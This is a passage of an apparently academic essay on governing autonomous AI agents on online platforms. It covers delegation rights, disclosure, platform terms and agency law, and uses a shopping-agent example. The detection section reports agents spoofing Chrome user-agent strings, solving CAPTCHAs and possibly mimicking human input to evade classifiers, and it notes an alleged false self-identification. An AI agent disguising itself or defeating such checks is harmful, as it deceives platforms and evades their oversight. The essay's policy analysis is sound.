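# Normative principles for governing autonomous AI agents on online platforms

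## Agents, principals and platforms: the background

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions online with little step-by-step human direction. People use agents to shop, book travel, send email and manage accounts, mostly on websites designed for human visitors. Governing agents on those sites means settling when a person may act through one, what agents and sites must disclose, how far a site may restrict an agent, and who is responsible for any damage. Most sites have settled only what agents must not do.

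Definitions of "agent" differ on borderline cases. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI systems that "plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments". Unlike a chatbot that only talks with its user, an agent also acts on outside things such as a flight-booking site, and it can work from a vague task where traditional software needs a fully specified one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, applies a test to each product. To qualify, a system must work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three calls to outside tools by itself), change things beyond the conversation, and adapt to instructions that leave out a lot of detail. A script that sends price alerts and a chatbot that only recommends a dishwasher both fail this test.

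Three parties besides the agent matter. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The provider is the company or person that builds or runs the agent. The platform is an online service that sets the rules under which others trade, communicate or publish on it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, define platform companies as businesses that stand between users and "products, services, and content". The broader term "online service" is useful here because Wikipedia, which is not a business, faces many of the same questions. One company can hold more than one role. Amazon runs both a marketplace and a shopping assistant, and Meta provides an agent that people can message in WhatsApp, which Meta owns. AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues point out, so a person or company behind the agent has to be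 responsible for what it does.

Suppose the pump in a shopper's dishwasher fails. The shopper has an account with a large online marketplace, with an address and a payment card on file, and tells an agent to buy a compatible pump there for no more than $60. The agent opens the marketplace in a browser, signed in as the shopper. It searches for pumps, reads the compatibility notes of several independent sellers, and buys one. The shopper is the principal, the company that runs the agent is the provider, and the marketplace is the platform. The seller is also a party, but nobody has consulted it about agents. The marketplace earns money from sponsored listings that the agent may skip, and it offers customers its own shopping assistant.

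### What agents can do now

Products already on sale can do this errand. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the September launch announcement for a personal agent, says that Muse has its own computer in the cloud. It opens a browser, fills in forms, negotiates, and pays with a one-time card number, and it checks with the person before it buys anything or sends an email. Later that month, OpenAI announced its own agents, called "dots". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* says their tasks include making travel arrangements, budgeting and writing code. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the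 user approves.

How well agents do such things depends on what one measures. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven browsing agents through 1,000 trials each on a purpose-built test website, where they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. All seven completed all the tasks, typically within three minutes. This autumn the card company Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or didn't ask obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. Agents are evidently better at operating a web shop than at choosing what to buy. In the dishwasher case, the agent is more likely to order a pump for the wrong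 model than to fail at the checkout.

AI agents still make few purchases. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that Stripe, a payment processor, recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share is roughly 0.05%. That figure excludes agents' purchases through other processors, and Stripe's head of economic research said the technology was three months old. Trust is also limited. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task and 23% trust it to handle a transaction. Platforms are therefore setting their rules with little agent activity to learn from.

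### Inside a person's account, or with an account of its own

In the dishwasher case, the marketplace records only the shopper as a customer, not the agent. This is a delegated agent, which acts within a task and limits that a user has authorised, usually inside that user's own account. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which argues for protecting such use, states that the user does not transfer the account to the agent and that the account gains no new rights. If the shopper cannot look at other customers' orders, the agent may not either. Commercial products are also moving towards delegated use. Meta plans to let Muse use logins that a person already has, and Manic (2026), in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*, reports that Muse browses the web as the user's own activity.

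Some agents have their own accounts. An editing bot on Wikipedia, for example, has a username and a public edit history, and other editors can complain about it or block it by name. Posting bots on social networks work in much the same way. *Not all who are bots are evil* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2022) studies automated accounts in public communication.

A delegated shopping agent and an editing bot raise different questions because only the shopping agent relies on a right that somebody already holds. The shopper may buy a pump, so the questions are whether the shopper may do it through software and whether the software kept to one pump and $60. Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, proposes that delegation should govern on whose behalf an agent acts and platform permission should govern where it may act. The two conflict when a platform refuses an agent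 that its own customer has authorised. An editing bot needs to be accepted as a participant. The other editors have to decide whether they want it there, how much it may publish and how it must label itself, since it can easily outproduce a large number of volunteers.

When a platform blocks a delegated agent, the person using it can lose their account as well, whereas a block on an editing bot stops only the bot. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) mention in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access in the style of OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a browser where the user is already signed in.

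Some cases fall into both categories, such as an agent that uses its principal's social media account to argue with strangers who believe they are talking to a human. The agent works inside a person's account but also takes part in public conversation, so it raises both the shopper's questions and the editors' questions.

### How sites have told software from people

Site owners built their controls for older software, mainly crawlers, which go through a site page by page to index or copy it.

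The oldest control is robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists the parts that crawlers should not visit. Martijn Koster, a webmaster whose site was overloaded by crawlers, proposed it in 1994. Compliance is voluntary. IETF's *RFC 9309*, the 2022 specification from the internet's main standards body, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". The user-agent string is a line of text that a browser or other program sends with its requests. MDN's *User-Agent*, a reference page for web developers, explains that servers can use it to identify the application, its version, its vendor and the operating system. ("User agent" here is an older term for the browser and is unrelated to AI agents.) The sender writes the string and can therefore falsify it.

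CAPTCHAs are small puzzles, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus, that people could solve but programs, for a long time, could not. A rate limit caps how many requests one visitor may make in a given time. An application programming interface, or API, lets software exchange structured data with a platform instead of reading its pages; the platform usually issues the access keys and can withdraw them. Terms of service are the contract between a site and its users, and they can prohibit automation outright. Pattison and colleagues name Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times among the companies whose terms restrict automated access. They say the older defences worked tolerably until about 2024, because most scrapers followed robots.txt and the rest were fairly easy to spot.

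An agent that drives an ordinary browser undermines nearly all of these controls. Wang and colleagues list three reasons why the usual signals fail. Many agents use a browser built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, so their user-agent strings look like an ordinary user's. If the agent runs on the shopper's laptop, its requests come from the shopper's home internet address. The underlying model can also solve CAPTCHAs. Rate limits do not help much either, because an agent searching for a pump for one person views no more pages than that person would have. The agent also doesn't need an API key when it can use the page meant for people. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that Muse uses structured connections where a merchant's systems support them and simulated form-filling elsewhere, which is slower and breaks more easily but works almost anywhere.

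Robots.txt was written for crawlers, and Staufer and colleagues found that agents acting for a user often ignore it. Perplexity, an AI search company, defends this by arguing that such an agent works like a human assistant. The terms of service still bind the user, but a platform can enforce them only against an agent it has noticed. According to Chaffer, Amazon alleges in its lawsuit against Perplexity that an agent falsely identified itself as Google Chrome.

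Few providers make their agents easy for sites to detect. At the end of 2025, only 7 of the 30 products in the index published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could check, while 6 explicitly used Chrome-like strings from home or local IP addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they came from.

Agents still type, click and scroll differently from people. Wang and colleagues recorded agents that pasted whole blocks of text, jumped to a button without moving the mouse, or scrolled instantaneously. They trained a classifier on 50 such behavioural features, using data from the seven agents and 56 student volunteers. It scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, while a classifier that used only the browser's technical characteristics scored 0.82. Bot detection from Cloudflare,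 a company that filters traffic for many websites, caught one of the seven agents.

Pattison and colleagues write that agents can avoid telltale mouse and scrolling patterns. The measurements suggest that the products, as shipped, did not do this, though a provider with a reason to do so could presumably add some human clumsiness. The near-perfect score may not carry over to a real marketplace, because it comes from a test site and a few dozen undergraduates. Some real customers have password managers that fill in forms all at once, or navigate by keyboard because they cannot use a mouse, and some of them would probably look like software. Even a detector that never erred would show only that software is at work. It could not distinguish the shopper's agent from one that buys up scarce goods for resale, or show that the shopper authorised the purchase.

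### Misuse control and normative frameworks

A platform can respond to all this with stricter bans and better detectors. This approach is called misuse control, which means governing agents only by forbidding, detecting and punishing unwanted behaviour. Makhortykh and colleagues found that the nine platforms they compared leaned towards it. Misuse control works reasonably well against spam and stolen passwords, but it helps very little with the dishwasher pump. If a general ban on automation covers the errand, the shopper loses a convenience that may have harmed nobody. If no ban covers it, misuse control doesn't settle whether the agent must identify itself, who pays for a pump that does not fit, or whether the marketplace may slow the agent down while promoting its own assistant.

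A normative framework is a set of principles that set out the rights, duties and justified limits of everyone involved, and that people can use to judge particular rules. Misuse control provides no standard for judging rules, so people can ask only whether a rule catches the behaviour it forbids. With a framework, a customer, a provider or a court can also ask whether the platform should have forbidden that behaviour at all.

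Technical protocols cannot fill the gap, because they specify only how machines exchange messages. Under Web Bot Auth, for example, an emerging scheme, a bot cryptographically signs part of each request so that the receiving site can confirm the bot's identity. A valid signature lets the marketplace verify whose agent has arrived, but the marketplace still has to decide whether to admit the agent or use the signature to block it. Pattison and colleagues, who argue openly from the consumer's side, think the main obstacles to useful agents have shifted from technical problems to access. Visa's 57% suggests that some technical problems remain, but a more capable agent would not settle the question of access.

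Training a model to behave well is different from building shared systems outside the agent. Chan and colleagues compare the first to driver training and the second to traffic lights and roundabouts. In an extension of their analogy, a normative framework would be the reasoning by which a town decides who has priority at a junction and what speed limit is fair. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) makes a related distinction between implicit norms, which are inside an agent and show only in its behaviour, and explicit norms, which exist outside it where others can refer to them. When the marketplace rejects an order, it cannot cite a disposition inside another company's model, and the shopper cannot appeal to one.

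Training also changes only the agent. A well-trained agent might keep to the $60, identify itself honestly and ask before paying, and the marketplace could still shut it out without giving a reason. Principles would have to bind the marketplace, the provider and the shopper as well. In practice they would depend on the other two kinds of work, since a duty to disclose has little effect without both a protocol to carry the disclosure and an agent that can reliably follow instructions.

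## Why rules against misuse are not enough

Makhortykh and colleagues compared how nine platforms govern automated agents and knew of no earlier systematic comparison. They found that platforms accepted many roles for agents but concentrated on policing a few kinds of misuse, and they called for a general normative framework. They were writing about the bots of 2020, such as customer-service chatbots, news feeds and scripts that undo vandalism, none of which could have made a purchase for a user. But their case for a framework does not depend on how capable the software is, and several of the platforms have since rewritten their terms, so we can check how well the case applies to the newer rules.

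### What platforms told bot developers in 2020 and 2021

The sample covered two social networks (Facebook and Twitter, now X), five messaging services (Telegram, WhatsApp, Viber, Discord and Slack) and two knowledge sites (Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions). The researchers left out Instagram and TikTok, where people mainly used bots to manipulate the promotion of posts. They collected most of the documents in August and September 2020 and the rest in April 2021, then sorted the relevant passages on a grid.

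The four rows of the grid are aspects of governance that a platform has to settle for agents, and the three columns are forms that governance can take. Policies are written rules. Mechanisms are technical limits and procedures, such as limits on what a bot can do through an API. Practices are norms that developers work out among themselves, which the researchers looked for on forums such as Reddit. Each cell below holds one example from the study.

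| | Policies | Mechanisms | Practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definitions** | Twitter: "an automated account – nothing more or less" | Telegram and Wikipedia require the word "bot" in the account's name | Developers' discussions hardly ever define agents |
| **Rights and obligations** | Wikipedia lets bots hold administrative rights | Telegram's tools let a bot delete posts and ban members of a chat | Discord developers run moderation bots that no policy explicitly allows |
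| **Forbidden actions** | Twitter and Discord forbid surprising users | Slack appears to treat a high rate of requests as a sign of misuse | Developers discuss attacks by bots that most official documents ignore |
| **Sanctions** | Stack Overflow gives a developer 72 hours to explain what a bot did | Human moderators decide on penalties at Telegram and Wikipedia | Developers report penalties for conduct that no published rule covers |

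Few of the nine platforms formally defined an agent. Most used very general terms or treated the idea as obvious, and this vagueness can hurt people as well as bots. Twitter, for example, judged automation by how often an account posted, and sometimes mistook humans for bots.

Bots had broad permissions. They could send messages and files, follow people on Twitter, write Wikipedia articles, and charge subscription fees on Telegram. Some could also moderate people. Discord's policies did not explicitly give bots that power, but its API did, and developers used it. The researchers cite a Reddit thread from a Discord community whose bot had banned about half the members. Discord's written rules did not cover this kind of abuse.

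Platforms agreed on very few duties. Telegram and Wikipedia required bots to identify themselves as automated, but the Western social networks, which drew most of the public worry about bots, did not. Telegram, WhatsApp and Viber barred bots from contacting a person first. Most of the remaining duties were aspirations. Twitter wanted bots to be helpful and responsive but offered no way to measure helpfulness, and Slack wanted them to exercise good judgement.

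Seven of the nine platforms banned spam, and typical spam is easy to recognise. But a developer cannot check a program against the ban on "surprising" users before releasing it, because whether a message surprises someone depends on what that person expected.

Penalties were hard to predict too. On Facebook, Twitter and Slack, they ranged from a warning to the loss of the developer's account, but the platforms did not explain which violations led to which penalty. Telegram, Discord, Viber, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia treated all violations alike and switched the bot off or restricted it. Stack Overflow sometimes blocked an IP address, which could shut out other people who shared it. Developers could appeal to Telegram through a bot that passed complaints to human moderators, whereas Twitter and Facebook mentioned little more than contacting their staff. The documents contained nothing about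 compensation for mistaken penalties.

Wikipedia was the exception in several respects. A community body, the Bots Approval Group, helped decide which bots could run, and a trial period let editors see whether a bot was useful. Wikipedia recognised in its policy that a bot can break a rule by accident, and it set out how to appeal. It still deactivated bots that broke the rules. Its requirement that bots be harmless and useful is as loose as Slack's "good judgement", but somebody had to look at what each bot did and decide whether it met the requirement. This works for an encyclopedia whose edits are all public. A messaging service could not easily do the same for private chats, and even Wikipedia has had hard cases since, including an AI editor that it banned.

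### The argument for principles, premise by premise

Makhortykh and colleagues do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Agents have useful roles on platforms as well as harmful ones.
2. Bans alone leave agents' permissions, their duties and people's remedies undefined.
3. Platforms apply undefined rules arbitrarily.
4. Therefore platforms need positive principles for agents in addition to bans.

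The platforms' own products are good evidence that agents can be useful, since companies would not build them if they thought automation was simply a form of abuse. X's *About automated account labels* cites bots that find vaccine appointments and bots that warn of disasters. In August X opened an API for business bots, and *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a café bot that takes orders in a chat so that they are ready for pick-up. Telegram invites developers to build AI chatbots and lets business customers connect bots to their accounts, according to its introduction for developers, *Bots*.

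The evidence for delegated agents is thinner. Pattison and colleagues concede that most older bots, especially those that ignored robots.txt, did more harm than good by copying competitors' prices, harvesting data or sending nuisance messages. They argue that AI agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now buy from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants, but this is mostly a forecast. The argument that rules against misuse are not enough requires only that some agents are useful and that a platform can treat those agents differently from the rest. Treating them differently is the difficult part. Registration and labels can help show what an agent is for, which detectors cannot do, but a platform that only bans things has no reason to set them up.

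A list of bans does not settle what agents are permitted to do on a platform. Makhortykh and colleagues note that prohibitions inversely determine which uses are acceptable, "or at least not punishable", which comes close to the legal principle that people in a free country may do whatever the law does not forbid. That principle works for law because the state may not punish people for anything else, whereas platforms keep that power. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) allow the company to limit any agent's access "at our sole discretion", so an agent that respects every listed ban can still lose its access.

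Lawyers who advise developers have to work around this. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, recommends that agents show a platform's terms to the user for approval, keep logs, identify themselves and obey robots.txt. It also warns that some platforms may challenge an agent even when its user has authorised it, and that the division of liability among developers, platforms and users remains unresolved. Duties and remedies are even harder than permissions to infer from a list of bans. A ban on spam doesn't establish whether an agent must show the account holder what it did, or how a developer can get a wrongly suspended bot reinstated. All nine platforms did allow bots to do certain things, and most imposed some duties, so the premise that they only ban misuse is a little too strong. But these permissions and duties were patchy and differed from site to site for no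 obvious reason.

The claim about arbitrariness is the weakest of the three. The evidence comes largely from developers' forum posts, and developers who have lost a bot have a motive to insist that they broke no rule. Makhortykh and colleagues acknowledge that documents cannot show how often arbitrary decisions occur. Vague rules also do not always lead to arbitrary decisions. Courts apply standards like "reasonable care" fairly consistently because judges give reasons, follow earlier decisions and know that a higher court may overrule them. Wikipedia's "harmless and useful" standard worked in a similar way because the trial and the approval group gave the phrase a meaning in each case.

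Vague rules plausibly become a problem when the platform enforcing them does not have to explain its decisions to anyone. The platform may well decide fairly, but outsiders cannot check. Better definitions would not be enough, because the platform could still apply a well-defined rule selectively without explaining why. A governance framework would also need to require platforms to give reasons for their decisions and provide some way to have those decisions reviewed.

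Clear rules are not enough, because a platform needs principles to choose between them. For example, it could ban all agents or allow any agent that signs its requests, and either rule would be perfectly clear.

### The case for vague rules, and for dealing with abuse first

In 2020 a developer asked on Twitter's developer forum whether a bot could post updates from their own website. A staff member replied that there was "no hard rule here", that Twitter's systems adapted, and that without this flexibility bad actors would find it easier to stay just inside the limits.

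It is reasonable to worry that publishing exact limits would help spammers. If Twitter had announced that it tolerated fifty automated replies an hour, spammers would have stayed just under that limit. Vague rules leave a few honest developers guessing what is allowed, but they reduce spam for everyone who reads replies. That may be a good tradeoff if spammers greatly outnumber honest developers.

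The volume of abuse also gives platforms some justification for dealing with it before they decide what well-behaved bots may do. In February X changed its API so that automated replies go through only if the original poster has mentioned or quoted the account. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, called the plan "Operation Kill the bots". In July the company removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, and Bier described X's core value as "an authentic pulse on humanity" (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). In October X began checking whether a human runs a suspicious profile (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026).

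One reply is that a platform can publish its rules without revealing the signals it uses to detect violations. Tax authorities similarly publish the tax code but do not disclose how they choose which returns to audit. A platform can also tell a suspended developer which rule the bot broke without explaining how it detected the violation.

The reply rule that X introduced in February is strict and public, but spammers gain very little by studying it because it sets no threshold to stay under. A bot can reply only if another person has mentioned or quoted it, which X can check. This suggests that secrecy helps most with rules about quantity, such as how many posts are too many, and much less with rules that depend on someone's consent, provided the platform can verify it. X can easily verify a mention, but marketplaces have no standard way yet to confirm that a shopper has authorised an outside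 agent.

Dealing with abuse first does not justify leaving permissions and remedies undefined permanently. Mass removals make remedies more urgent. A count of removed accounts does not show how many were removed by mistake, and if X was wrong about one account in a hundred, 420 account holders lost theirs wrongly. Treating every agent as hostile can also cause some of the evasion that platforms complain about, because a developer has good reason to drop an honest label that only gets the agent blocked. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which platforms seldom distinguish malicious bots from user-authorised agents, while developers work to get around the blocks.

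### How far current terms have closed the gaps

Platforms now define agents better than they did in 2020. Amazon, which was not in the study, defines an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous ..." for a person or organisation. That covers the agent buying the pump, and it may cover a browser extension that tries out discount codes. X now describes a bot as "a programmatic X account created and belonging to your project", with a name and a user ID but no password or login. Discord still uses the definition that the 2022 study quoted, a separate type of account dedicated to automation. X's and Discord's definitions fit agents with their own accounts, while Amazon's also fits delegated agents.

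X's *Automation rules* (2026) still contain the line "Don't surprise or mislead users", but it is now accompanied by much more specific rules. An app may act in someone's account only if it has clearly described the automated actions, the user has expressly agreed to them, and it stops at once when the user opts out. Giving an app access to the account does not count as agreement, and the app must ask again if its purpose changes substantially. Discord's *Developer Policy* (2024) no longer contains the word "surprises". It requires explicit permission before an app changes a user's account or starts a process on the user's behalf. Telegram requires bots to behave "in a reasonably predictable manner", and explains that a bot may use a privilege only for the purpose for which it was granted, and that users must be told about significant changes and given a chance to opt out.

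All three companies have turned an appeal to users' feelings into requirements about consent, and Telegram and X add requirements about later changes. Developers can check a program against these before releasing it. The requirements also weaken the old argument for keeping rules vague, because X, Twitter's successor, has written down much of what Twitter's staff said they could not.

Platforms also require more disclosure than they used to. Twitter used to ask developers to disclose that an account was a bot, but gave them no clear way to do it. X's developer guidelines now require an "Automated" label on the profile, a note in the bio on who operates the bot, and a link to an account that a human manages. Amazon requires every agent to name itself in the user-agent string of each request and to answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. The agent may not imitate human typing or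 complete CAPTCHAs. Amazon's separate policy for sellers, which has applied since March, requires agents to identify themselves and to stop if the company asks.

Permissions are more detailed, though still uneven. X gives developers lists of what bots may do. For instance, a developer may run one account that posts when the Hubble telescope passes over San Francisco and another for Hong Kong. But no bot may like a post, and a bot that writes replies with AI needs X's written approval in advance. *Telegram Unveils AI Bot Revolution with 10+ New Features* (Moen, 2026) reports that in May Telegram let users call AI bots into any chat and let bots communicate with each other. Discord's policy is closer to pure misuse control, since all 21 of its numbered rules begin with "Do not".

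X and Discord allow delegated agents to act only through their official APIs. X lets an app work in a user's account through the API but forbids scripts that operate the website. Discord bars people from automating an ordinary account outside its API and may close the account if it detects this. These restrictions serve a purpose, since Discord's *Platform Manipulation Policy Explainer* (2024) lists automated user accounts among the sources of spam. But X and Discord also set the limits on their APIs, and X charges for commercial use. An agent that uses a browser to do what its user could do by hand breaks the rules even if it behaves well.

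Detailed rules are not always consistent. Under X's *Automation rules*, scripting the website "may result" in permanent suspension, while under its developer guidelines a permanent ban is automatic. The rules forbid following accounts in bulk or indiscriminately, but the guidelines appear to rule out automated following altogether. A developer who reads only one document could easily misunderstand X's policy.

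Remedies have changed least. Telegram decides at its sole discretion whether a bot has operated "well within" its guidelines, and it may then remove the bot, the developer's account or both. It also owes developers no notice, compensation or explanation when it changes who can use its bot platform. Discord is somewhat more forthcoming. When an app enables users to break Discord's community guidelines, Discord considers the extent of the violations and whether the developer was negligent or intended them. Amazon's section on agents sets no criteria for limiting an agent and no procedure for contesting a limit.

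Amazon's customers have also lost a public forum for such disputes. PPC Land (2026) reports that the version of the terms that took effect on August 14 keeps the section on agents and sends most customers' disputes to individual arbitration. A customer can still go to small claims court if the dispute qualifies. An arbitrator's award has no effect on later cases between Amazon and other customers, so if a shopper won a dispute about an agent, later shoppers could not rely on that result. Courts make "reasonable care" workable by building up decisions that others can consult, which this kind of arbitration prevents.

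Several companies have reserved freedoms for their own software. X forbids developers to train AI models on its data but makes an exception for Grok, its in-house model. In October Meta published draft terms that treated a business's continued use of its platforms as consent for Meta to crawl the business's websites with bots and create test credentials to access them. *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta changed the wording after complaints. X sets a stricter standard of consent for outside developers than Meta's draft did, since they cannot treat even a user's decision to let an app into an account as consent.

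Suppose the shopper's marketplace had Amazon's terms. The agent looking for a pump would have to identify itself in every request, not solve CAPTCHAs, and say that it is a computer when asked. It might follow all of these rules and still cost the marketplace money by skipping the sponsored listings. Amazon's advertising services brought in $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, so the marketplace would have a real incentive to shut the agent out to protect that income. If it did so without giving the shopper a reason, it would not have broken any of its own rules on agents.

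## Delegation: does a user's right of access extend to the agent?

If the marketplace shuts out the agent looking for a pump, the shopper could reasonably complain that the marketplace has turned away a customer. Pattison and five colleagues base a principle on that complaint. They work in philosophy, law and computer science, and they published their paper in July 2026 to start a public debate about agents' access before platforms and providers settle the matter privately. One works for Imbue, which makes agent tools and would presumably gain if platforms had to admit agents.

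The paper proposes three principles. Delegation means that a user who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorised agent. Two-way disclosure means that agents identify themselves and show that somebody has authorised them, while platforms disclose how they treat agents. Proportional restriction means that a platform may limit agents only to address a concrete risk, and only by the least restrictive means that works. Delegation is important because a marketplace would have little reason to justify its restrictions to people who had no claim to use an agent.

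### The argument

The shopper is already entitled to search the marketplace and place orders. An agent that does this for the shopper is using the shopper's entitlement, not claiming its own. If the agent keeps to its task and to every limit that binds the shopper, blocking it stops the shopper from doing something they are entitled to do, so the marketplace needs a justification. Pattison and colleagues call this a "strong presumption" against blocking, which the marketplace can still overcome. Under terms like Amazon's, by contrast, the marketplace can block the agent without giving a reason.

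*Delegation Rights* defends a narrower version of the right, which leaves the user's account and its limits unchanged. The user must be able to withdraw the agent's permission at any time. Because the right concerns only how a user exercises an existing entitlement, it gives nobody a claim to a new API or a licence to defeat CAPTCHAs.

*The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) describes another version, by the economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas. It also requires the agent to identify itself, collect no more data than the transaction needs, and work through the user's own browser. The browser condition would apparently exclude Meta's Muse, which browses from a computer in the cloud. It is hard to see why the computer's location should affect what the shopper is entitled to, though it has mattered a good deal in court.

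### Assistants, surrogates and browsers

Pattison and colleagues support the argument with three comparisons, the most developed of which is with agency law, the law on when one person may act for another. In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr (2016) describes setting up a Gmail account to receive students' assignments and giving an assistant the password to collect them. Kerr argues that the assistant's access was as lawful as Kerr's own, because the assistant was acting for the account holder. Kerr contrasts this with Brian Rich, who paid an employee of one of LendingTree's customers for a password and then used the company's financial data for his own ends, which put him in the same position as someone who had stolen the password. A delegate who starts out with permission must also keep to the purpose it was given for. In an older case, a man gave an employee his house key to feed the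 pets, and the court held that the employee trespassed by using it for something else.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another. Under this definition, an AI agent is not a legal agent. The official commentary, quoted in Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026), calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The law can therefore treat either the software as the shopper's tool or the company that runs it as the shopper's delegate. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that in August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called Perplexity's shopping agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes".

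Pattison and colleagues describe the agent as both a tool and a delegate, but the two descriptions fit poorly together. Unlike a tool, a delegate owes loyalty and can exceed its authority. If the agent is a tool, the shopper is acting personally and delegates nothing. If the provider is the delegate, a company with its own commercial interests is working inside the shopper's account. The principle can survive under either description, but the second calls for more safeguards.

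Agency law mostly settles when a delegate's act counts as the principal's. It does not generally oblige other people to deal with a delegate, and a landlord may insist on meeting a tenant in person. So the law supports the claim that the agent exercises the shopper's entitlement, but not that the marketplace has to accept the agent. Some acts cannot be delegated, and the American Law Institute states that a delegate's performance of such an act does not count as the principal's. The shopper can have an agent buy a pump, but a review that describes fitting the pump has to come from someone who fitted it.

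The second comparison is with a medical surrogate, who may decide on treatment when a patient is unconscious. A hospital that ignored the surrogate would be ignoring the patient's own authority. But the patient has no other way to decide, while a shopper whose agent is blocked can still order the pump by hand. The shopper loses some time and the agent's help with comparing pumps. The comparison works much better for someone whose disability makes the site's forms unmanageable, because banning agents comes close to denying that person access.

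Pattison and colleagues also compare an agent to a browser. A website should not turn people away for using Firefox instead of Chrome, and they see using an agent as the same kind of choice. *Delegation Rights* points out, however, that even a browser extension usually leaves the user to decide on and carry out each transaction. The comparison works for an agent's clicking but is weaker when the agent also chooses what to buy, as the pump agent does. If that agent misreads the compatibility notes, the marketplace has to process a return and an independent seller may get an angry review, neither of which would result from the user's choice of browser.

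### If services can forbid account sharing, why not agents?

Many services forbid customers to share an account even with other people. Netflix limits sharing to one household and had begun to enforce the rule by 2023, according to Security Boulevard's *Netflix* (2023). If Netflix can stop a subscriber from lending a password to a friend, it is not obvious why a marketplace cannot refuse a customer's AI agent. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something they would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer, so the service loses no sale by letting it in.

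This explains Netflix's rule, but it applies to human delegates as well as software, since Kerr's assistant was not a lost customer either. The relevant test seems to be whether the delegate acts for the account holder. A principle built on that test would also protect human assistants, which is probably an improvement. But an agent can also serve people who would otherwise have been customers. With one subscription to a trade journal, it could summarise every issue for an entire office, including people who might have subscribed themselves.

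The claim that AI agents "do not derive private benefit" from access is true of the program but doubtful for the company behind it, which may earn fees or want the data. *AI Agents are not ready* raises a related point about loyalty, arguing that agency law treats each relationship as one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, developers and toolmakers all shape what an AI agent does. Wu would presume that a provider inherits the user's authorisation until the platform shows that the provider used the session for its own purposes. Pattison and colleagues similarly hold that an agent goes beyond its scope when it collects training data for its provider.

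US courts have been stricter about shared passwords than any of these writers. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Sharing Passwords Can Violate Criminal Anti-Hacking Laws* covers a 2016 ruling in which the dissent compared the accused to a man invited in by a houseguest, whom nobody would convict of breaking and entering even if the homeowner objected. Kerr agrees with the dissent only in part. He would let an account holder give access to a delegate but to nobody else, because a customer who could let anyone in would nullify the decision of the computer's owner about whom to admit. This is a good reason to limit the delegation principle to tasks an agent carries out for a particular user.

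### Speed and volume

Rinehart observes that a human shopper is "rate-limited by biology", while an agent can run many copies of itself at once. An agent looking for one pump could open every listing on the site, and platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that a single agent query may produce 20 times the traffic of a human user. A shopper who uses such an agent is arguably claiming more access than the marketplace offered.

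Pattison and colleagues require an agent to stay within limits that would also constrain its user. Read strictly, this would exclude an agent that checks a price every second, since nobody could do that by hand. It would also remove much of what makes agents useful. The benefits Pattison and colleagues list include comparing prices and monitoring opportunities, which agents do well because they don't get tired. A more workable reading is that the user is entitled to certain actions, such as viewing listings and placing orders, and that the platform may cap how often anyone performs them.

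A cap deals with server load but not with every effect of agents' speed. For example, OpenAI's dots can already start price-match claims, and a shop may be able to afford price matching partly because few customers bother to claim. If agents claim for all their users, the shop may drop the policy even though no customer has exceeded an entitlement, and customers who never used an agent would lose it too. The effects of a general right are therefore hard to predict from single cases like the pump, though this is not a reason to deny any one shopper an agent.

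Mistakes are also harder to stop when an agent works quickly. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* notes that an agent that loses authority halfway through a task carries on if it has no way to escalate the problem, whereas a person stops. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. The argument for delegation assumes that the agent keeps to its task, which is a riskier assumption for software than for Kerr's assistant.

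### What the user agreed to

The marketplace can reply that the shopper accepted its terms, and that if those terms exclude agents, the shopper may only buy pumps by hand and has no broader right to pass on to an agent. Rinehart reports that eBay's user agreement now explicitly bans "buy-for-me agents".

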